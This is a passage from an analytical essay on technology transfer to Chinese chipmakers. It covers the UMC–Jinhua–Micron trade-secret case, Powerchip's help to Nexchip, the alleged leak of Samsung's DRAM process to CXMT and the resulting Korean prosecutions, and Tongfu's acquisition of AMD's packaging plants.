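SMIC had been running fabs for about 15 years when it took on its hardest processes, but Fujian Jinhua and Nexchip started without that experience. Local governments backed both companies in the mid-2010s, and each company relied on a Taiwanese chipmaker for the process its new factory would run. Jinhua, in Fujian province, wanted to make DRAM with help from the foundry UMC. The United States cut Jinhua off from American suppliers in 2018, before it had reached volume production. Nexchip, in the city of Hefei, began by making display chips on an old process from Powerchip, a smaller Taiwanese foundry. By 2026, Nexchip had overtaken Powerchip in sales.

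### UMC's DRAM project

In May 2016 UMC told the Taiwan stock exchange that it would develop DRAM technology for Jinhua, as Shen reported in *UMC to help develop DRAM manufacturing technology for China firm*. Jinhua would pay about $700 million, with $300 million for equipment and the rest for development work, payable in instalments as the work progressed. UMC would then transfer the process to Jinhua's fab, and the two companies would share the technology.

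UMC made logic chips to other companies' designs and did not make DRAM. A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and a transistor lets the charge in or out. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second. A capacitor that holds too little charge loses its bit before the next rewrite. To store enough charge in a small area, manufacturers etch holes dozens of times deeper than they are wide and line them with thin films. UMC knew how to run a fab, but it would have learned very little about building these cells from making logic chips.

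In December 2017 the American memory maker Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in a federal court in California. It alleged that UMC had recruited Micron engineers in Taiwan to obtain Micron's DRAM secrets, that UMC had learned from stolen files, and that Jinhua was to benefit. A federal grand jury indicted both companies and three former Micron employees in September 2018.

UMC later admitted much of this, but only as it concerned its own conduct. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*, UMC hired Stephen Chen from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, made him a senior vice president and had him lead the negotiations with Jinhua. Chen hired two more people from Micron, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, who brought confidential information with them. UMC's IT department found Micron material on Ho's computer. Chen then approved two laptops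 that were not connected to the company network, so that staff could read Micron's files without the IT department noticing.

When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives, a phone and a laptop. The investigators recovered only one of the two off-network machines. That same month Chen became president of Jinhua and took charge of its memory factory.

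According to the admitted facts, Wang used a file containing Micron's trade secrets to adjust UMC's design rules, which set the smallest widths and gaps that a process can make reliably. In a common layout, a DRAM cell takes up six times the square of the half-pitch, so a company that can reliably make a half-pitch of 25 nanometres instead of 28 fits about 25% more cells into the same area. A newcomer would normally find the safe limit slowly, by making test wafers and seeing which ones failed. A competitor's design rules show roughly where that limit lies, although they do not explain how to etch the holes.

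UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020. It accepted three years' probation and a $60 million fine, the second largest ever in an American criminal trade-secret case, and agreed to help prosecutors pursue Jinhua. In return, the South China Morning Post reported, prosecutors dropped the charges of economic espionage and conspiracy against UMC. UMC described the remaining offence as one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret, but the deputy attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, said UMC had stolen the secrets so that China could become self-sufficient in memory chips without spending its own time or money. This prosecutor's interpretation of the motive is odd, since Jinhua was paying UMC for the research and building a factory complex that Bloomberg's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* puts at $6 billion.

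### Jinhua on the Entity List

The Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List at the end of October 2018, a few days before the Justice Department announced the indictment. The decision rested partly on theft, but officials also argued that Jinhua was close to mass-producing DRAM, probably with American technology, and that the extra supply could threaten the American companies that provide memory for military systems. Suppliers now needed a licence to send Jinhua anything under US jurisdiction, and officials would deny applications by default.

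American toolmakers soon withdrew the engineers who were installing and adjusting machines at the site, and UMC suspended its development work. The machines already in the building stayed there, but Jinhua lost the help it needed to get them working together, along with American spare parts, materials and any machines still to come. The timing was very bad because the fab was still tuning its process. Press reports in early 2019 said that Jinhua expected to halt production that March as American supplies ran out. *Taiwan's UMC to Pay $60m Fine to Settle US Trade Secrets Case* (Cheng and Li, October 2020) described Jinhua as a company "once expected" to challenge Samsung and SK Hynix eventually.

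The listing also restricted a process that the later China-wide rules would not have covered. By most accounts, Jinhua's first DRAM was in the 30-nanometre class, well above the 18-nanometre limit set in October 2022.

Jinhua survived. In late 2024 the trade press named it, along with the larger Chinese memory maker CXMT, as a seller of cheap DDR4, an older type of DRAM. These reports are weak evidence of a recovery because they do not establish how many wafers Jinhua was processing, at what yield, or who had helped it finish developing the process. If they are right, the listing delayed Jinhua by several years but did not shut it down.

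### What the acquittal settled

Micron settled with both companies before the criminal case against Jinhua ended. UMC agreed in November 2021 to pay Micron an undisclosed amount. In December 2023, Micron and Jinhua agreed to drop their claims against each other worldwide, on undisclosed terms. Neither settlement established whether Micron's allegations were true.

In February 2024, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, found Jinhua not guilty after a non-jury trial, according to the Reuters report in GDN Online's *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations*. She ruled orally, according to Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). Bloomberg reported that she ruled prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data.

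Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Jinhua itself was guilty. UMC had already admitted using some of Micron's secrets, so the acquittal does not mean that the DRAM project was free of them. But UMC's guilty plea bound only UMC, and a company that pays another to develop a process may receive stolen material without knowing it. Chen's move to Jinhua looks bad, but it does not by itself prove that he took Micron's files there or that Jinhua knew about them.

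Jinhua's acquittal did not decide whether it belonged on the Entity List. The Commerce Department can list a company because of a risk to national security or foreign policy, without a conviction, and an acquittal does not oblige it to reverse the decision. Jinhua had been on the list for more than five years when Chesney ruled, as Xu noted in *Chinese Chipmaker Fujian Jinhua Is Cleared of IP Theft by US Court* (2024). The listing hurt Jinhua much more than the conviction hurt UMC, which admitted a crime, paid its fine and went on buying American machines.

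### Powerchip's process in Hefei

Powerchip left the Taiwanese stock market in 2012 after heavy losses on DRAM and rebuilt itself as a foundry. In June 2015 it signed an agreement with Hefei Construction Investment, owned by the city of Hefei, to back a new chipmaker there. Powerchip would provide the manufacturing technology and probably take a stake of less than 10%, its spokesman Eric Tang told reporters, according to Customs Today. Much of Powerchip's revenue already came from China.

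Work on the fab began that October. TrendForce's *Major Foundries Ready to Battle* (2015) put the cost at 13.53 billion yuan and planned capacity at 40,000 wafers a month, with production to start in 2017. The first products would be driver chips for large LCD panels, made on a 0.15-micron (150-nanometre) process. eeNews Europe's *PowerChip plans Chinese fab for display, sensor ICs* says the partners also planned to use 0.11-micron and 90-nanometre processes and to make image sensors and logic chips.

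A display driver turns image data into the voltages that set the brightness of each pixel. It handles higher voltages than a processor, so the smallest transistors are of little use, and a fab can print it without immersion lithography or multi-patterning. Powerchip already made these chips in Taiwan, so it could give Hefei a working process and advice from people who had dealt with the usual faults in that process.

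As with IBM's licence to SMIC, the owner had agreed to the transfer, and the technology was far older than anything the later American rules defined as advanced. Taiwan's government did review its chipmakers' investments in China, and it expected them to keep their newest processes in Taiwan.

The best-documented transfer of a person is that of Nexchip's chairman, Tsai Kuo-chih, a former president of Powerchip. He is also an executive director, according to Nexchip's *Global Offering*, the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing in July 2026. Reuters' *Taiwan's legacy chip industry contemplates future as China eats into share* reported in February 2025 that Powerchip had no active role in managing Nexchip. Both can be true, since Tsai chairs the board as a former Powerchip executive and not as the company's representative. But he still brought Nexchip the judgement of someone who had already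 run a chipmaker, which a licence does not include.

Nexchip started slowly, even though Powerchip was a willing teacher and the process was old. According to its draft Hong Kong prospectus, Nexchip began volume production of 110-nanometre display drivers in 2017 and reached a capacity of 10,000 wafers a month in 2018, a quarter of the original plan. The company also writes there that new Chinese fabs generally improve their yields slowly because they have little familiarity with the particular process and have to keep readjusting their equipment.

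Nexchip then grew very fast. The broker's report *晶合集成首次覆盖报告* (2023) gives revenue of 1.5 billion yuan in 2020 and 10.05 billion in 2022. Capacity in 2022 was 1.26 million wafers a year, or about 105,000 a month. The pandemic chip shortage, the concentration of the world's display industry in China, and state money all helped. Citing the US industry association, Nikkei Asia's *China's Nexchip has global ambitions as legacy chips thrive in AI's shadow* reports that Chinese foundries' capital spending from 2015 to 2023 exceeded their revenue by 12%, while companies elsewhere invested about a third of theirs.

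Nexchip has also moved beyond its first processes. It began volume production of 55-nanometre display drivers in 2022, and by July 2026 its most advanced process in mass production was 40 nanometres, according to Nikkei Asia. A new plant, which TrendForce reports will cost 35.5 billion yuan, is to make 55,000 wafers a month at 40 and 28 nanometres.

It is harder to tell how much of this Nexchip developed itself. Its Hong Kong prospectus lists 67 patents that it considers important or potentially important. All are Chinese patents, the earliest dates from November 2023, and the only named owners are Nexchip and its affiliates. They cover subjects such as image sensors and methods of correcting mask patterns for scanner distortions. The list suggests that Nexchip now does a good deal of its own process engineering, but patents rarely disclose the underlying recipes, so the list cannot show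 where those recipes came from.

### From partner to competitor

Powerchip's chairman, Frank Huang, said in 2017 that the company's Taiwanese plants could process 100,000 wafers a month but still fell far short of demand, and that the new plant in Hefei would relieve them (Taipei Times, 2017). By May 2024, Powerchip was naming Nexchip and SMIC as major rivals. It told the Taipei Times (2024) that Chinese foundries had expanded in display drivers, image sensors and power-management chips, and had slashed prices to win customers.

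Huang told Reuters in 2025 that Powerchip could no longer do business in chips for use in China. "We must exit, otherwise, there's no way to survive," he said. Powerchip planned to make fewer display drivers and sensors and to shift towards stacking logic and DRAM chips together. Reuters reported that Beijing's call to buy local had forced Powerchip to give up its once-lucrative business in chips for Chinese panels, and that Nexchip had used steep discounts to gain market share.

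Nexchip's revenue per wafer has fallen, which is consistent with the complaint about prices. Its 2025 revenue was 10.39 billion yuan, according to its draft prospectus, and it produced 1.67 million wafers that year, or about 6,200 yuan per wafer. In 2022 the figure was about 8,000 yuan if the fab ran at full capacity, and more if it did not. The mix of products also changed, so price cuts don't account for all of the fall. Net profit in 2025 was only 4.5% of revenue.

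Huang's explanation is less convincing for Nexchip than for the industry as a whole. He told the Taipei Times (2023) that American export curbs had made Chinese chipmakers turn back to older technology, but Nexchip had been making older chips since it opened, five years before the October 2022 rules. Competition also does not explain all of Powerchip's troubles. Powerchip's revenue fell 42% in 2023, which the Taipei Times attributed to inventory adjustments.

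By 2025 the two companies were about the same size. In the draft prospectus, the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which Nexchip paid for its market figures, put Nexchip's revenue that year at $1.50 billion. It put the revenue of an unnamed Taiwanese foundry, whose description fits Powerchip, at $1.40 billion. It also ranked Nexchip first in the world in making display drivers for other companies, with 23.3% of the market. TrendForce ranked Nexchip eighth among the world's foundries by revenue in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of Powerchip.

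Powerchip's stake in Nexchip stood at 19.08% in July 2025, well above the 10% Powerchip had once expected. That month the Powerchip group's holding company agreed to sell 6% of Nexchip to Huaqin, a Chinese electronics manufacturer, and to give up one of its board nominees, according to Nexchip's shareholder notice *关于持股5%以上股东拟协议转让公司股份暨股东权益变动的提示性公告* (2025). Nexchip (2026) announced the sale of another 5% in April 2026, in a notice with the same title, which cut the stake to 8.07%. New shares issued in the Hong Kong listing then diluted it to just over 7%. The holding company also promised Huaqin that it would keep about 5% of Nexchip for three years unless Huaqin's subsidiary agreed otherwise.

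At the agreed prices, the two sales were worth about 5 billion yuan before tax. The Taiwanese side therefore both gained and lost from the Hefei venture, but the gains and losses fell on different companies. The holding company sold the shares, while the competition hurts the listed chipmaker, Powerchip Semiconductor Manufacturing, of which the holding company owns only about a fifth.

Powerchip later tried to sell its expertise without taking a stake. In 2023 it signed a preliminary agreement to provide the technology for a fab in Japan that the financial group SBI would own. According to the Taipei Times (2024), it withdrew in October 2024 because it thought that taking full responsibility for running someone else's plant for more than ten years was impractical. The obligation may have had as much to do with financing as with engineering. Even so, it suggests that the backers of a completely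 new fab may want a much longer commitment from a technology partner than the 11 months in which IBM helped SMIC produce its first 45-nanometre chips.

### Know-how with and without machines

Jinhua and Nexchip both received Taiwanese know-how, but only Nexchip kept its access to foreign machines. Comparing them gives some support to the view that know-how is of little use without equipment. Jinhua had a very expensive factory, a president who had come from Micron's Taiwanese business and a process well into development, yet it could not reach volume production on schedule after its suppliers left.

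But Jinhua lost UMC at almost the same time, so its failure cannot show whether it needed the machines or the partner more. The toolmakers also withdrew some know-how when they called their engineers home. The case is better evidence that a new fab depends on several kinds of continuing outside help than that machines matter more than knowledge.

Jinhua also started with less developed technology than Nexchip. Powerchip gave Nexchip processes for products it already sold, while UMC was developing DRAM for the first time. No factory had yet run UMC's process in volume, so nobody could tell Jinhua's engineers what yield to expect or which step usually went wrong. Even if every American supplier had stayed, Jinhua might have spent years making memory at a loss, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the DRAM market and had far lower costs than a beginner. Nexchip sold a simpler product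 to a large local industry and had been in production for about three years when the shortage pushed up prices.

The partners had different reasons to stay. Powerchip owned shares in Nexchip and wanted its capacity, while UMC was earning a fee from a project that had led to its criminal indictment. Nexchip opened in 2017, before the United States had put any of these chipmakers on the Entity List. If Nexchip had been listed in October 2018, when it was small and its staff were still learning to run the equipment, it might well have stalled as Jinhua did.

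UMC's other project in Fujian is more closely comparable to the Jinhua one. UMC (2014) announced a joint venture in Xiamen with the city government and Fujian Electronics and Information Group, a provincial state company that also backed Jinhua. UMC planned to invest $1.35 billion over five years and expected to hold 30% by 2016, CDRinfo reported. It insisted on keeping its 28- and 14-nanometre production in Taiwan, according to Lien and Shen's *UMC to build 12-inch fab in Xiamen, keep 28/14nm production in Taiwan* (2014). In May 2016, the month of the Jinhua agreement, UMC was moving machines into the Xiamen plant (UMC, 2016).

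That plant began production at the end of 2016, and UMC later bought out its partners. It made logic chips on processes UMC already owned, so UMC had no need to hire a competitor's engineers. This suggests that Jinhua's legal trouble came from the source of its DRAM know-how rather than from having a Taiwanese partner or a Chinese province's backing. The Xiamen plant can't separate the effect of the Entity Listing from the difficulty of making DRAM either, because it too made an easier product and kept its American suppliers. That would take a Chinese DRAM maker that started at about the same time and could keep buying foreign equipment, and CXMT, in Hefei, comes close.

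## CXMT: DRAM knowledge brought by Samsung engineers

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) was founded in Hefei in 2016, the year Jinhua signed its agreement with UMC, and is now China's largest DRAM maker. It kept its access to foreign machines after the United States cut off Jinhua's. South Korean prosecutors say CXMT also used a much better process than Jinhua, one that Samsung had just brought into production in South Korea. By late October 2026, courts in Seoul had convicted two former Samsung employees over the transfer, and most of the other defendants were contesting the charges.

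The process makes 18-nanometre DRAM. Prosecutors say that Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing it and that no other company was selling such memory at the time (Yang, 2025, *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT*). Memory makers call the nodes between 19 and 10 nanometres the "10-nanometre class", so some reports of the case call it 10-nanometre DRAM.

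### Recruitment and Project Hefei

Much of the inside account comes from a defendant surnamed Jeon, who joined Samsung in 1987 and spent 28 years there estimating the cost of equipping chip factories. After he left in 2015, an interpreter for CXMT's chief technology officer offered him a job planning equipment purchases in Hefei, according to 채 (2026), *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, which relays reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. Other Samsung engineers followed. CXMT offered them at least twice their old salaries after tax and reportedly guaranteed some of them as much as 3 billion won (about $2 million).

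The company hid some of these hires. Several Koreans joined under the name of a fertiliser company that CXMT had set up, or travelled to Hefei through other cities, and executives called Samsung "Yellow Mountain". Jeon confirmed in court that CXMT had told staff to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby. 이 (2026) reports in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* that anyone arrested or stopped from travelling was to send four hearts on the messaging app WeChat. People at CXMT evidently expected legal trouble over the hiring, but that does not prove that each of them knew of a stolen document.

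In August 2016, just after joining CXMT, Jeon helped present its executives with an investment plan titled "Hefei (H) Project" for an 18-nanometre DRAM process. Prosecutors treat the document as a timetable for theft. They say CXMT expected to have Samsung's process recipe plan by September and its key engineers by October (Dexter, 2026, *Подробный план по краже технологий Samsung появился через пару месяцев после основания*, relaying the Korean outlet NoCut News). A process recipe plan is the written form of the recipe, which for Samsung's version of this memory has about 600 steps.

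The courts have so far accepted less than this. In its October 2026 ruling on Jeon's appeal, the Seoul High Court accepted that he had compiled information on equipment investment but found that he had taken no direct part in development. Jeon says that he contributed little to the document and knows nothing about 18-nanometre technology, because his experience at Samsung stopped at 40 nanometres. Any new chipmaker's plan would include dates for having a recipe and hiring engineers, so the significance of this plan depends largely on whether it specified Samsung's recipe.

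Jeon supports the prosecutors' reading. On 11 August 2026 he testified that CXMT's chief executive and chief technology officer had set out to develop DRAM by taking Samsung's recipe, according to 권 (2026), in *HBM 잘나가자 삼성·SK하이닉스에 특허공세…美 소송부터 中 기술유출까지*. Tom's Hardware reports in *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM* that he also said the company had no research facilities when it was founded and did not intend to do its own research. But he was appealing against a seven-year sentence at the time, and the appeal judges later counted in his favour that he had testified in other CXMT cases, so his account needs support from documents or from witnesses with less to gain.

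### Twelve handwritten pages

Investigators say that an engineer surnamed Park, who had worked on Samsung's 18-nanometre process, copied process information into a notebook by hand in September 2016, before leaving the company. The notes filled 12 pages. Copying by hand leaves no download record or file for a security system to flag. Prosecutors told Reuters that the notes covered equipment specifications, the sequence of steps and ways of improving yield, and that CXMT later used them to reconstruct the manufacturing process. Dexter's report attributes the copying to Jeon, but Jeon had left Samsung in 2015.

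If the 12 pages covered about 600 steps, each page held about 50, or roughly one line per step. A line has room for the step's name, the machine and a few settings, but the full settings for a single etch can include dozens of values. The notes therefore probably gave the order of the steps and their main conditions rather than the full settings for each one.

The order of the steps is valuable on its own because each step affects the ones around it. For example, heating a wafer to improve a new film also moves the atoms that earlier implants put into the silicon, so an engineer who adds a heating step has to recheck those implants. A newcomer that knows the right order avoids many such checks.

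The history of CXMT's recipe fits the accusation. Prosecutors told the appeal court that the company first designed a process of 536 steps, which grew to 615 after an ion implantation specialist joined. 채 also gives 615 steps but credits Park, whom JoongAng Ilbo describes as a process architect, so the two accounts may concern the same person. According to Jeon, the first version was poor, but the recipe came together quickly after Park arrived, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards.

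The added steps are only circumstantial evidence, because an honest specialist might also have seen that 79 steps were missing. Most of the other defendants similarly say they did not know that the recipe had come in illegally, and that engineers from Samsung developed the process by pooling their experience and memories.

It is hard to say whether a group of engineers could reproduce the recipe from memory. Jeon told the trial court that former Samsung engineers could, then told the appeal court that they could not. An engineer who ran one group of steps for years may well remember their order and approximate settings, and a team with someone from each area could rebuild a good part of the process. They would be unlikely to reproduce Samsung's paperwork. According to Dexter, prosecutors say that CXMT's documents kept internal labels and comments typical of Samsung's. If the court agrees,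 those labels and comments will be much stronger evidence of copying than the number of steps, as the copied typing errors were in TSMC's allegations against SMIC.

In 2018 CXMT committed 1.5 trillion won to a "one-pass" investment, ordering all the machines for a planned level of output at once instead of starting with a small line. Jeon testified in September 2026 that no company would do this without a recipe that was sure to work, so he was "100%" certain the recipe was Samsung's. This inference is weak, because Jinhua also built a very expensive factory with an unproven process. On 1 October Jeon told prosecutors that when the recipe grew to 615 steps, he had only suspected a leak. The two answers are compatible if the investment later convinced him.

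### Fitting the recipe to other machines

Yang reports that prosecutors believe CXMT adapted Samsung's stolen recipe to its own equipment and validated the results, which enabled it to reach production in 2023.

Even a small difference between two etching machines can be awkward to correct. Suppose an etching machine at the first fab removes 300 nanometres of film in 60 seconds. If the second fab's machine etches 4% more slowly, it leaves 12 nanometres of film at the bottom of each hole, which may block an electrical contact. Running the second machine for 62.5 seconds clears the film. But if it also etches 3% faster at the edge of the wafer than in the middle, the longer run cuts 9 nanometres too deep at the edge. No single etching time then suits the whole wafer, so the engineers have to change the gas flow or the power, which can alter the slope of the hole's walls and therefore how the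 next film fills it.

The differences are larger when the machines come from different makers. In atomic layer deposition, a machine builds a film in repeated cycles, each adding a fraction of a nanometre. If Samsung's machine adds 0.1 nanometres per cycle and the new fab's adds 0.09, 60 cycles produce a 6-nanometre film at Samsung but only 5.4 nanometres at the new fab. In a DRAM capacitor, a film that is 10% too thin lets more charge leak away. The new fab needs about 67 cycles to reach 6 nanometres, and then has to check that the more slowly grown film has the same electrical properties.

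People who have run the process before can shorten this work. They know which settings need great precision and which can drift, and what a particular pattern of dead cells usually means. They also know why particular steps are there, which a recipe rarely records. For example, an engineer trying to save money might remove a second cleaning step that looks redundant, while a former Samsung employee may remember the failures that led Samsung to add it.

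Prosecutors say Korean managers led the adaptation at CXMT. A former Samsung department head surnamed Kim ran the first development team, and Yang, another former Samsung employee, led the second phase. Chen and Hsiao, in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT*, name two more defendants, a team manager called Shin and a chief officer called Kwon. Prosecutors say the second team worked from Samsung's designs and tested the resulting process until CXMT became the fourth company in the world to mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM.

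CXMT may also have had help from outside Samsung. According to Yang, investigators found that it had obtained DRAM technology from SK Hynix through a supplier. Suppliers are a plausible source because their engineers work inside several customers' fabs.

CXMT took about seven years to get from Park's notebook to mass production, even with the recipe it allegedly copied from Samsung, which had developed the process in five. But Samsung began with decades of experience in DRAM. Jinhua is a fairer comparison, because it started at the same time as CXMT, and it fell well behind. CXMT had foreign machines, a team from the market leader and, if the prosecutors are right, a proven recipe, so the comparison cannot show how much of its lead came from the recipe.

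### Accusations, convictions and appeals

Investigators discovered the transfer years later, while looking into a different leak. In 2022 Kim came under suspicion over a South Korean toolmaker's designs for deposition equipment. Financial News (2026) names the toolmaker as Eugene Technology. Investigators searching a server found a PowerPoint file with photographs of Samsung's 18-nanometre recipe. According to 채, Park later complained to Jeon that the head of development had taken pictures after being told not to.

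| Defendant | Accusation | First judgment | Appeals and present position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, first head of development | Leaking Samsung's process and using it at CXMT | Guilty, February 2025: 7 years and a fine of 200 million won | 6 years in July 2025; 6 years 4 months after a retrial in April 2026; fine unchanged |
| Bang, former employee of Eugene Technology | Conspiring with Kim to leak the toolmaker's designs | Guilty: 2 years 6 months | Same sentence on appeal; 3 months more after the retrial |
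| Jeon, equipment planner | Joining in the illegal acquisition and use of Samsung's process | Guilty, 22 April 2026: 7 years | 5 years on 22 October 2026 |
| Yang, Shin and Kwon, second development team | Leaking Samsung's technology and using it in development | None reported by late September 2026 | Prosecutors charged them in October 2025 |
| Park, process architect | Copying the recipe by hand | None | In China, under an Interpol red notice |

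Kim's first appeal succeeded in part. The judges found that he had not directly taken part in leaking some of Samsung's core technology, according to Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*. They also considered that he had gone to China to support his family after losing his job and struggling to find another in South Korea.

The Supreme Court overturned that judgment on 15 January 2026, ruling that partners who pass secrets to each other in order to use them together commit a separate crime from the use itself. The lower courts had treated the exchange as part of the use. Asia Business Daily's *Use and Acquisition/Disclosure of Trade Secrets Constitute Separate Offenses* explains why the Supreme Court disagreed. Under the lower courts' reasoning, partners who swapped secrets and then tried but failed to use them would be guilty only of an attempt, for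 which a judge may reduce the sentence, while partners who swapped the same secrets with no plan to use them would be guilty of the full offence. The ruling removes this advantage for those who tried to use the secrets, but it added only four months to Kim's sentence.

Jeon denied the charges throughout his first trial, but the court found that he had conspired with others and used Samsung's technology knowing it had been leaked. On appeal he admitted wrongdoing and apologised to Samsung. The High Court took two years off his sentence, citing his limited role and cooperation. Both sides then had a week to appeal to the Supreme Court.

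In December 2025 prosecutors announced charges against ten people, five of them in custody. JoongAng Ilbo counts Jeon and Yang among the ten, so the ten seem to include people already charged in May and October, and adding the announcements together would count them twice. An indictment is only an accusation, and the convictions of Kim and Jeon do not establish what Yang or the others knew.

CXMT, Samsung and SK Hynix all declined to comment to Reuters on the December charges. CXMT has disputed a different accusation, which concerns its customers and connections rather than the origin of its recipe. *"군용 칩 만든 적 없다"…中 CXMT, 美 국방부 상대 블랙리스트 취소 소송* (진, 2026) reported in August 2026 that CXMT had sued the US Defense Department to get off a list of companies that support China's military, saying that it had never made military chips.

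### The estimated losses and the link to HBM

Prosecutors have given three sums, which measure different things. The 1.6 trillion won is what Samsung spent developing the process. It gives a rough idea of what a competitor might save, but it doesn't measure the harm to Samsung, which kept the process and went on selling memory made with it.

The second figure, 5 trillion won ($3.56 billion), is the estimated fall in Samsung's sales in 2024 alone. Calculating it requires assumptions about how much CXMT would have sold without the recipe, how many of its customers would have bought from Samsung instead, and how much its extra supply lowered prices. Chen and Hsiao report the total but not those assumptions. Lost sales also exceed lost profit, because Samsung would have had to pay to make the chips.

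The third estimate, "at least tens of trillions of won", is the least precise. Yang uses it for the losses of companies such as Samsung, while 유 (2026), in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”*, applies a similar figure to the whole South Korean economy. It is probably best read as the prosecutors' view that the damage was very large.

Prosecutors also say that the stolen process gave CXMT a basis for developing stacked memory (HBM). This is plausible for the individual memory dies, because a company needs dense DRAM with good yields before it can stack it. Yields matter more in a stack because one bad die can ruin the rest. If each die in a stack of eight has a 99% chance of working and the stacking never fails, 92% of stacks work. At 95%, only 66% do. Manufacturers test the dies before stacking them, but some faults appear only later.

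Making HBM requires stacking DRAM dies, which an 18-nanometre DRAM recipe does not cover. The manufacturer has to etch vertical holes through each die and fill them with metal, grind the dies very thin without cracking them, join thousands of connections and remove the heat. The 12 pages, as prosecutors describe them, covered DRAM manufacturing. They may have helped CXMT indirectly, by giving it a product to sell and engineers with experience of a modern process. CXMT would still have needed to develop the stacking technology or get it elsewhere, so the leak can explain only part of any later success in HBM.

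### Criminal law and export controls

South Korea had designated the 18-nanometre process a national core technology. The act that regulates exports of such technology also criminalises acquiring it illegally, using it or leaking it abroad. Prosecutors charged Kim under this act and the unfair competition statute. They did not need to show that a machine had crossed a border or that the recipe contained anything American.

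US export controls would have done little to stop the copying, because the process was South Korean, not American. Park also allegedly took it to China six years before the United States imposed its China-wide limits on support for DRAM at 18 nanometres and below.

A smaller case shows a limit of the South Korean law. In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee, another defendant surnamed Kim, who had leaked secrets about image sensors to Chinese companies while looking for a job. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) reports that one of the companies was HiSilicon, Huawei's chip unit. Some of the material concerned hybrid bonding, a way of joining chips directly through their metal contacts. 서울신문's *중국이 무섭게 추격하는데…SK하이닉스 비밀 빼낸 전 직원의 형량* (2026) reports that the court upheld the conviction but held that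 judges must decide whether hybrid bonding was an "advanced technology" by the standards in force at the time of the offence. This protects defendants from rules written later, but it also means that the government has to recognise a technology's importance before someone takes it. Samsung's DRAM process was already on the national list, so the CXMT cases have mainly been about who took it and who knew it had been taken.

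South Korea's new espionage offence probably will not close the gap. Since 13 September 2026, collecting or passing on state secrets for any foreign country has carried a minimum sentence of three years in prison. Previously the offence applied only to spying for an enemy state, such as North Korea. But 박 (2026), in *[기자수첩] 1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로…산업스파이는 ‘간첩’일까*, points out that national core technologies do not automatically count as state secrets, nor Chinese companies as the Chinese state. A bill by Ko Dong-jin, a legislator and former chief executive of Samsung, would extend the offence to cover foreign companies and national core technologies, and raise the minimum sentence to ten years. 박 favours reform but warns that the wording should not discourage ordinary job moves and joint research.

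### Prosecution ten years after the event

Jeon's appeal ended just over ten years after the presentation in Hefei. By then CXMT had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue, and its engineers had run and changed the process for so long that they no longer needed anyone's notes. Prison sentences cannot remove that knowledge, and they punish individuals while the company that allegedly planned the transfer and profited from it keeps its factories.

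Prosecution can do more to protect processes that have not yet leaked, because it can deter other engineers. Its deterrent effect depends on the chance of getting caught. Prosecutors say that CXMT paid Yang and two colleagues between 1.5 and 3 billion won over four to six years, three to five times their Samsung salaries. If an engineer sees a one-in-ten chance of a six-year sentence, the expected penalty is about seven months in prison, which some people would accept for that much money. According to 유's report, 90% of South Koreans want tougher punishment. Longer sentences would raise the expected penalty, but detecting leaks within months would also raise it and might stop a rival before it had adapted the recipe.

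The judgments also suggest a cheaper remedy than punishment. Korean chipmakers might keep some experienced people out of competitors' fabs by paying them to stay or helping those they dismiss find work in Korea. The court that convicted Jeon doubted that Samsung had adequately compensated staff for keeping its secrets, and Kim went to CXMT after he had lost his job and could not easily find another.

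If the courts accept Jeon's testimony, Samsung could eventually use it against CXMT at the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports, according to 권 and TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026). Samsung would still have to prove its case there, and CXMT could challenge Jeon's testimony because he changed his story on appeal. CXMT would lose sales in the United States under a ban, but its fabs could keep using the process for customers everywhere else.

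## Tongfu and YMTC: technology licences in both directions

Tongfu Microelectronics, which packages and tests chips for other companies, bought control of two plants from AMD, the American processor designer, in 2016. The deal included a permanent licence to the technology used there. AMD was a willing seller, whereas prosecutors say CXMT used Samsung's process without permission. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of NAND, also started with foreign help, but Samsung and SK Hynix have now reportedly taken licences to YMTC's own patents.

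### How packaging joins processors and memory

A packaging plant cuts a finished wafer into separate chips, or dies, and adds the electrical connections that link each one to other components. In flip-chip packaging, the die has tiny solder bumps on its face. The plant turns it face down on a substrate, which is a small, dense circuit board, and melts the bumps to make the connections. It then fills the gap with resin to keep the joints from cracking, because the die and the substrate expand by different amounts as they warm up. Finally, it attaches a lid to carry heat away and tests the packaged chip.

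An AI processor also needs very fast access to memory. In 2.5D packaging, the plant puts the processor and several stacks of HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board. In 3D packaging, it stacks dies vertically. Both methods allow many short connections. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines, each carrying up to 6.4 gigabits a second, or about 819 gigabytes a second in all. An ordinary memory module with 64 lines of the same speed carries about 51 gigabytes a second.

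### What AMD sold

On 29 April 2016, affiliates of Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics, as Tongfu was then called, bought 85% of the two AMD subsidiaries that ran the plants in Suzhou and Penang, Malaysia. They paid about $371 million, and AMD kept the other 15%, according to AMD's *8-K* filing (2016). China's national chip investment fund put up roughly three quarters of the money, according to *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026). The American committee that screens foreign takeovers did not review the sale, which counted as a routine restructuring.

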